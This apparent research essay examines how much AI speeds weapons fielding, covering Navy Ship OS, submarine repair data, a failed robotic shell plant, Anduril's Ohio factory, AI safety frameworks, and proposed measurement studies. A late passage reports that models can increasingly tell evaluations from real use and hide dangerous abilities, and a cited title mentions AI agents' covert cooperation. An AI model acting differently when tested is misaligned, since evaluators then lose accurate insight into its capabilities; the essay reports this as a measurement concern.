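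Breaking Defense reports that the first contract lasts two years and is meant to reach 100 suppliers. After that, the Navy hopes the companies will pay for the software themselves. "We have to prove the value," said Mike Gallagher, who leads Palantir's defense work. Ground News' *U.S. Navy Hires Palantir to Reorganize Shipbuilding Supply Chain With AI*, an aggregator's summary, says that Palantir's pay depends on measurable results, such as getting a valve delivered in 10 months instead of 12. If the summary is right, a 1.2-fold speedup counts as a success under the contract. That is far smaller than 960-fold and much easier to believe, because workers still have to cast, machine and test the valve.

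### Submarine output and repair delays

The yards are not yet building submarines noticeably faster. Oakley's GAO testimony to Congress, *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding* (2026), put their pace in June 2025 at one Virginia-class boat a year, half the Navy's goal. Shephard's *Anduril’s $6.6bn wager on fixing America’s submarine bottleneck* put output at 1.1 to 1.2 boats a year in October 2026, about the same as in the early 2020s. The Navy's shipbuilding plan of May 2026 promoted Ship OS by citing the same two trial results as the December announcement.

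This is only weak evidence against the software. Ship OS was ten months old in October, and a submarine takes years to build.

Repairs take less time than construction, so any benefit should appear in repairs sooner. Total maintenance delays fell from 1,400 days in fiscal 2024 to 800 in fiscal 2025 and 500 so far in fiscal 2026, according to Navy figures that Gossrow reports. Fiscal 2024 doesn't seem to have been an unusually bad year. *15,000 operational days lost due to US submarine maintenance delays, GAO finds* (Peck, 2026) gives a ten-year total that averages 1,500 days a year, though GAO and the Navy may count delays differently.

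Two-thirds of the improvement came in fiscal 2025, before the Navy launched Ship OS, although the trial at Portsmouth may have helped a little. Vice Admiral Rob Gaucher, who directs the Navy's submarine programs, credited the spare parts the Navy had stocked over the past three years. He also pointed to simpler administration. The Navy now certifies suppliers up to 60 percent faster in some areas, and contractors that used to have hundreds of separate contracts now have a handful.

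These changes suggest that officials can cut a lot of clerical delay by changing procedures. They also make AI's contribution harder to measure, because the yards are getting new software, more spare parts and simpler contracts at about the same time.

Poor records could make it even harder. Oakley describes a GAO review of the Pentagon's 15 most expensive investments in submarine builders and suppliers. Officials had documented a starting measurement, an expected result and any tracking of that result for only a few. The files for a $254 million improvement to one builder's facilities contained no monthly or quarterly updates. Those investments came before Ship OS, and the Navy says it is working on better measures.

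### Contracts, tests and security approvals

Contracting, test analysis and security approval involve a lot of reading and writing, which language models do well. One example is the search tool for procurement law that Green built over two weekends. However, Green's 300-fold saving was in the labor of writing the tool, and it doesn't measure how much sooner a contracting officer signs a contract. An officer who finds the right rule in a minute may still have to wait months for Congress to pass a budget.

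Officials can shorten some of these waits without any software. In July 2026, the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin announced most of the large Patriot contract as an "undefinitized contract action." CSIS explains that this lets work begin before the two sides have settled all the terms, particularly the price. But GAO considers such contracts risky, partly because the government may pay for unnecessary work if its requirements change.

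In testing, AI could sort flight data and draft the final report, although sharing the data before officials sign the report would save much of the same time. Neither change would increase the supply of target missiles for tests.

AI can also create new work for testers. Kane and Chaudhry point out that generative models change constantly, so it no longer makes sense to test a model once and then use it for years. They also want operators to get more training, so that they neither trust a model too much nor ignore it. A weapon containing such a model could therefore need more testing and training than the one it replaces, even if testers have faster tools.

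AI could speed up security approval a lot if most of the 12 to 18 months goes into preparing documents, but if most of it is spent waiting for a few qualified reviewers, AI-written applications might just lengthen the queue. In May 2026, the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of advanced AI models on its most highly classified networks to eight. Kane and Chaudhry say it did not expand its evaluation staff or infrastructure to match. They also report that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which are supposed to speed up other work.

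### A robotic shell factory in Texas

The Army's new artillery plant in Mesquite, Texas, was meant to show how much automation could improve production. It was designed to make the hollow steel bodies of 155 mm shells, which workers at another site fill with explosive. In late 2022 the Army hired General Dynamics to set up the plant, and it held an opening ceremony in May 2024, described in the U.S. Army's *Army inaugurates Universal Artillery Projectile Lines facility* (2024).

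*Fiasco in the Factory* (Coburn, 2026) draws partly on interviews with 36 current and former employees of the company and the government. It reports that robot arms moved blocks of steel heated to 1,800 degrees in and out of a machine that sometimes shot out flames. The arms got covered in oil and caught fire. They also swung into carefully calibrated equipment and dropped steel on the floor. The machine meant to stretch the steel into shape often cracked it. General Dynamics received $533 million, but the factory produced no usable shells.

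The Pentagon's inspector general reached much the same conclusion in July 2026. It found that Army officials had accepted "an unproven production process because equipment was already available," according to Breaking Defense (2026). The company missed its first milestones within seven months. CBS News' *Defense watchdog finds new 155mm artillery plant failed to produce parts* gives a lower cost of $469 million, possibly because the two figures don't cover the same payments.

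Mesquite was a failure of automation, and AI is not named as a cause in any of these accounts. Better AI might have stopped an arm before it hit something, but it would not necessarily have kept the steel from cracking, because the forming process was unproven. The contract was also exempt from the normal rules, so the Army moved quickly before the project failed.

The failure affected the whole country's output. Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026) reports that the Army was making 36,000 shells a month in March 2026, when its goal had been 100,000 by October 2025. The metal bodies were the limiting factor. Another automated plant, in Camden, Arkansas, is meant to complete 50,000 shells a month, according to the U.S. Army's *New production facility opens to streamline Army artillery production*. The plant fills shell bodies, so a shortage of them limits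 its output however fast its machines are.

Bloomberg Government's *General Dynamics Will Spend $200 Million to Reboot Ammo Plant* (2026) reports that General Dynamics will restart the Mesquite plant with its own money and end its partnership with Repkon, the Turkish contractor on the project.

### Anduril's factory in Ohio

Anduril took nearly the opposite approach at Arsenal-1, its new factory near Columbus, Ohio, which makes an uncrewed fighter called the Fury. "You're not going to see a bunch of robotics," the company's head of manufacturing said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins*. Anduril wanted to increase production as fast as possible with simple equipment, then look for improvements.

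Anduril began production in March 2026, three months early. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril Begins Production of ‘Fury’ Drones at New Arsenal-1 Factory* describes a line of 22 workstations with 30 employees, who had started training in California the previous summer. The company showed the factory's first finished aircraft on July 27, 18 months after announcing the site, according to WYSU's *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone* (2026).

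One aircraft in about four months is still very little output for a factory that has cost around $1 billion. Anduril's initial goal is 50 a year, or roughly one a week. It says the line could make 150 a year, but in March it did not have orders for that many.

Arsenal-1 has done better than Mesquite so far, but their products are too different for the comparison to show whether automation helps. Anduril designed its aircraft to be easy to assemble, so Arsenal-1 may not need many robots, while a plant that presses hot steel into tens of thousands of shells a month probably does. Arsenal-1 is better evidence that it helps to design a weapon with the factory in mind.

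### Four kinds of remaining time

How much AI can speed up the later stages depends on what people are doing, or waiting for, during them.

| Kind of time | Examples | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical and analytical work | Schedules, contract files, test reports | Current AI, if officials accept its output |
| Physical work | Forging shells, welding hulls, installing pipes | More workers and machines, or reliable robots |
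| Waiting fixed by physics or chemistry | Curing a rocket motor, running an engine for a set number of hours | A different material or process |
| Waiting fixed by law, budgets or politics | Annual budgets, contract protests, bans on foreign parts | Decisions by officials and legislators |

Engineers can change even a step that depends on chemistry. The Camden plant, for instance, has a new air-cooling system for curing explosives. AI might help chemists find a propellant that cures faster, but the Army would then have to test it, and manufacturers would have to learn to produce it. Roaten reported in 2024, in *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*, that starting up production of explosives and propellants was taking a long time even though funding was available.

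Suppose an order for an existing missile takes 48 months from the budget request to delivery, with each step starting only when the previous one ends. Clerical and analytical work takes 8 months, physical work (including queues for machines) takes 24, curing and similar waits take 4, and budgets and approvals take 12. If AI makes the clerical and analytical work ten times faster, the order takes 40.8 months, a 1.18-fold speedup. If robots also double the speed of the physical work, the order takes 28.8 months, more than half of which goes to curing and similar waits, budgets and approvals.

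These durations are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If clerical work took 24 months and physical work took 8, faster clerical work alone would bring the total down to 26.4 months. A career program office employee might find these durations more realistic, while a shipyard foreman would probably choose the original ones.

### Optimistic and skeptical readings

An optimist can argue that Ship OS has already cut weeks of work to minutes and has barely begun to spread. A submarine needs parts from a huge number of companies, and one late valve can hold up everything around it. If AI removes a few weeks of clerical delay at each supplier, the submarine could be finished months earlier. The Navy hopes for this, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Hires Palantir to Reorganize Shipbuilding Supply Chain With AI*. Robots would come later, and the failure at Mesquite is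 weak evidence of how they would perform in a factory with a proven process.

A skeptic can accept the trial results and still expect little change. The skeptic would argue that shortages of welders, castings and forgings held up the submarine, not the planners' 160 hours, and that the supply of these has not increased. CBO (2026) found that delays in Navy shipbuilding had kept growing over the previous year.

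Most of the favorable numbers come from the Navy, Palantir or Anduril, which all benefit if the projects look successful. Such promises have a poor record. At the Mesquite ceremony in 2024, the Secretary of the Army was "confident" that the Army would reach 100,000 shells a month by the end of that year, but almost two years later it was making about a third of that.

But exaggeration is a fairly small problem for claims about individual tasks. If the Navy overstated its scheduling gain tenfold, the software would still be 96 times faster than the planners. The task probably did get much faster in the trial, though the gain is likely to be somewhat smaller in everyday use. The claim that submarines will therefore arrive sooner deserves much more doubt, because the trial results don't measure that.

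Comparing delivery times at suppliers that adopted Ship OS with those at similar suppliers that did not would distinguish between the two readings. The Navy's submarine programs have about 27,000 suppliers, and the first contract covers up to 100, so there should be plenty without the software to use for comparison. If delivery times fell from 12 months to 10 at valve makers with the software but stayed at 12 at the others, the optimists would have good evidence. If both groups improved equally, the spare parts and simpler contracts would be a likelier explanation. The companies will also have to decide around the end of 2027 whether the software is worth paying for, though their decision will be weaker evidence of its value if they can pass the cost on to the Navy.

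## Measuring the effect of AI from design to fielding

In the 144-month example, AI cut design time by 90 percent but total time by only about 22 percent. Someone who knew only the reduction in design time would greatly overestimate how much sooner the weapon could be fielded. The reduction in total time also depends on how long the other stages take and whether design is on the critical path.

Choosing between tools by design speed can even favor the one that gets the weapon fielded later. Suppose a second tool only halves design time in the same example but catches so many faults that one test round in ten fails, instead of one in two. It saves 18 months of design and 16 months of testing, so the program takes 110 months, compared with 111.6 months for the tool that designs ten times faster.

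### What AI companies and evaluators measure

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they look for in their models. These frameworks don't include a test of how much AI speeds up the design of conventional weapons, such as missiles and drones.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to measuring this effect. One of its thresholds covers AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could upset the global balance of power. It lists weapons development among these fields, but for now Anthropic evaluates the threshold only for AI research. Its reasons are that AI research probably suits current models better and is easier to assess, and that faster AI research could quickly lead to the other dangers. For weapons, the last reason holds only if better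 AI soon leads to better-armed forces, which conflicts with the bottleneck view.

The policy makes a distinction similar to the one between design uplift and fielding uplift. A model can cross the threshold if AI capabilities start to advance twice as fast as they otherwise would, but a footnote explains that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily have this effect. Anthropic (2026) clarified the wording in April after readers found the earlier version ambiguous. Measurement is getting harder even in this field. In February, the company said that ruling out that a model had crossed its earlier threshold for AI research required more subjective judgments than it would like, as it had already noted in two system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

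Other frameworks cover weapons only if they are chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers these along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and risks from AI research and from models with unintended goals. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar list. It counts harm as severe if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A few conventional missiles could do that much harm, but the framework has no category for conventional weapons. OpenAI says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that physical barriers such as access to fissile material are significant. Secrecy and physical barriers would also complicate a test of missile design, though to a lesser degree.

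OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable for OpenAI to track it. Faster missile design might well fail the last condition if the bottleneck view is right, because other countries would have years to respond.

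Government and international assessments have a similar gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons but has no chapter on conventional weapons. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) also concentrates on chemistry, biology, cyberattacks and loss of control. In August 2026, the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable AI models but decided not to release it, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't check whether the framework covers conventional weapons.

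Some of these omissions are deliberate. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls military uses an important part of AI safety but covers only civilian settings. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) excludes defense because laws such as the EU AI Act exempt purely military systems, and governments often don't publish the rules that apply instead. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, does warn that people could misuse civilian AI to develop weapons systems. Diplomats discuss military AI separately, at the United Nations and at a series of international summits. As SIPRI describes them, those talks cover weapons that select their own targets and other military uses of AI, not how quickly engineers can design a missile.

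### Lessons from software and drugs

Researchers in software and drug development have already compared the speedup in one stage with its effect on the whole process. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave 16 experienced developers 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterward believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. Weapons engineers responding to a survey could also report that AI sped up their work when it had slowed them down.

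In METR's follow-up, the problem was instead that many developers had become unwilling to do certain tasks without AI and kept them out of the study. In February 2026, METR reported that developers from the first trial now took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent less, though both results were consistent with no effect. METR suspected that the true gain was larger because of the missing tasks. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so these numbers are more useful as a lesson in measurement than as an estimate of what AI can do now.

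Other data track what happens to code after it is written. Google's DORA program surveys software teams about how often they release code and how often releases fail. In its 2024 data, a 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5 percent fall in the amount of software delivered and a 7.2 percent fall in stability. In 2025, teams that used more AI delivered more, but their releases were still less stable. Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work, reported in 2025 that developers on teams with heavy AI use completed 98 percent more code changes, while the time colleagues took to review changes rose by 91 percent. These are correlations, and Faros AI has a commercial interest in its findings. But the review delays closely resemble the queue that could form at a missile test range if AI produced many more designs.

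Drug development is a closer comparison for missiles because its trials are also physical and slow. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for a lung disease and design a drug, rentosertib, in about 18 months. The results of a trial with 71 patients came out in June 2025, more than five years after the project began. Patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 milliliters of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The stage that AI sped up took less than a third of the time elapsed by then, and the drug still needed larger trials.

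*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase I trials, which mainly test safety, compared with a historical average of roughly 50 percent. In Phase II, which tests whether a drug works, about 40 percent passed, close to the usual rate, but only ten molecules had got that far. If the Phase I rate has risen from 50 to 85 percent and the Phase II rate has stayed at 40 percent, the share of drugs that pass both phases has risen from 20 to 34 percent. A developer would then need about 40 percent fewer candidates for each success, although each candidate's trials would take as long as before.

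Drug researchers can calculate such rates because companies have to register most trials publicly. Weapons have no equivalent registry, and a manufacturer can abandon a failed design without telling anyone outside the program.

### Five measures of fielding

A defense ministry could track fielding uplift with five measures.

| Measure | What to record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time from need to first usable unit | The date of the first written request, and the date a trained unit can use and maintain the weapon | Officials can choose convenient dates |
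| Time from countermeasure to response | The date troops report the problem, and the date most of them have a working fix | New code and new hardware need separate averages |
| Units in service after one, three and five years | Working weapons with trained crews, counted from the first usable unit | Budgets and combat losses also affect the number |
| Share of designs that pass testing | Designs that pass their first full test, out of all designs tested | It rises if tests get easier or developers take fewer risks |
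| Rework after testing | Months from a failed test to a successful repeat, divided into redesign, building and waiting | Staff have to log their time in the same way |

The measured effect of AI depends heavily on the starting date. The Precision Strike Missile's official cycle time covers only about half of the years from Milestone A to initial operational capability. If a ministry used AI mainly in the earlier half, which it leaves out, the official cycle time would reflect little of the benefit.

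The pass rate needs to be reported with the number of designs tested. If eight of ten designs pass before a ministry adopts AI and 40 of 100 pass afterward, the rate has halved, but the ministry has five times as many usable designs. It has also used test ranges for 60 failed designs instead of two.

Records of rework would help most to settle the dispute about bottlenecks, because they would show how much of the time after a failed test is spent on redesign and how much on building or waiting.

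Ruzic also wants the Pentagon to measure how long it takes to field a new version of a weapon and to adapt to countermeasures. Ruzic's preferred measure is cost per effect, which divides a program's cost by results such as targets destroyed. In one example, a $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target, while a $30,000 attack drone that destroys one costs $30,000. The comparison depends heavily on how many targets the Reaper destroys. If it destroyed 1,000, the two drones would cost the same per target. The calculation also leaves out the Reaper's missiles, crew and surveillance work, and the measure would give no credit to a weapon that deterred an attack without being fired.

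Comparisons between countries have to use the same measure on both sides. Ruzic contrasts Western acquisition timelines of 5 to 10 years with adversaries' adaptation cycles of 6 to 18 months. The first figure covers new weapons from concept to deployment, while the second seems to cover mostly changes to weapons already in use. Some of that gap would exist even if both sides worked equally fast.

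### Studies that could show cause and effect

Even good measures can't show by themselves that AI caused an improvement. To test whether it did, researchers could match programs that use AI design tools with programs that don't, based on type of weapon, cost and technology readiness, then compare how long they took.

There are too few weapons programs to measure the effect easily. Suppose program cycle times typically differ from the average by about four years (the standard deviation). To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a two-year saving at the usual level of statistical confidence, researchers would need about 63 programs that used AI design tools and 63 that didn't. GAO's 2026 assessment covered 75 major programs in total. If matching similar programs removed half the variance, 32 pairs would be enough, but the study would still take more than a decade. Choosing an earlier endpoint,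 such as the first full test, would shorten it. Matching also can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. For example, the best managers may adopt new tools first, and researchers could then mistake the effect of good management for the effect of the tools.

*Staggered adoption* can deal with some of this. An organization introduces a tool at different sites on different dates, and researchers compare the change at the first sites with the change at sites that don't have it yet. The Navy could study Ship OS this way. If delivery times fell from 12 months to 10 at the first group of factories and from 12 to 11.5 at the rest, researchers would attribute a month and a half of the reduction to the software. The result is more reliable if officials choose the first factories at random.

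The two groups can still affect each other. If the first factories work faster and take up more of the inspectors' time, the others wait longer and the tool looks better than it is. If the others copy the new methods early, the tool looks worse than it is. The study also needs good records from before the tool arrived, and the Navy had documented a starting measurement for only a few of the submarine investments that GAO reviewed.

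A *timed exercise* would give an answer within months. Organizers could ask 40 teams to design, build and test a small drone that carries a first-aid kit over a set course in wind and rain. They would draw lots to decide which 20 teams could use AI design tools. An independent judge would test every drone, and teams that failed would have to redesign and try again. The organizers would time each stage, so the exercise would measure both design time and total time. Halfway through, they could withdraw a common motor from sale or interfere with a radio band, then time how long each team took to adapt.

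A rescue drone is harmless but much simpler than a missile, with no explosives to certify, no classified network and no supplier with a four-year waiting list. The exercise would therefore probably overstate how much AI shortens a large weapon program, though it might be fairly accurate for small military drones. Each group would also have only twenty teams, and one late parcel could change a team's result by weeks. Organizers could reduce this problem by giving every team the same parts on the first day, but that would remove one of the delays they were trying to study. As in METR's second trial, good engineers might refuse to take part if they had to work without AI.

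Secrecy is a bigger problem for matched comparisons and staggered adoption than for exercises. A ministry could let researchers with security clearances use the full records but publish only averages for groups of programs. That would keep details of individual weapons secret, but outsiders couldn't check the work, and the ministry might publish only favorable results. It could reduce that risk by announcing the measures and the publication date before the study began.

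### Why design uplift is still worth measuring

Evaluators can measure design uplift early, sometimes before a model is released. For example, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said that, after evaluations over the previous few days, the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By contrast, a major weapon program that started with a new AI tool in 2026 and took the average time would reach initial operational capability in about 2038, when the result would be of little use to anyone deciding who should have access to the tool.

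Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model is in practice, a problem they call the "evaluation gap." They also report that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed. A test of AI on design tasks could therefore overstate what engineers gain in daily work, or miss an ability that a skilled team would later find.

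Another reason to measure design uplift is that later stages may speed up after an assessment is complete. If every other stage in the 144-month example also became ten times faster, the program would take 46.8 months with the old design methods and 14.4 with the new ones. The design tool would still save 32.4 months, but that would be 69 percent of the program's length without the tool, up from 22 percent. A war could quickly cause part of this speedup, and a country that had already finished its designs could start building them at once.

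An evaluator who finds that AI makes weapons design ten times faster could publish that result with the assumed length of every other stage, so that others can recalculate the total time from design to fielding when one of those stages changes.
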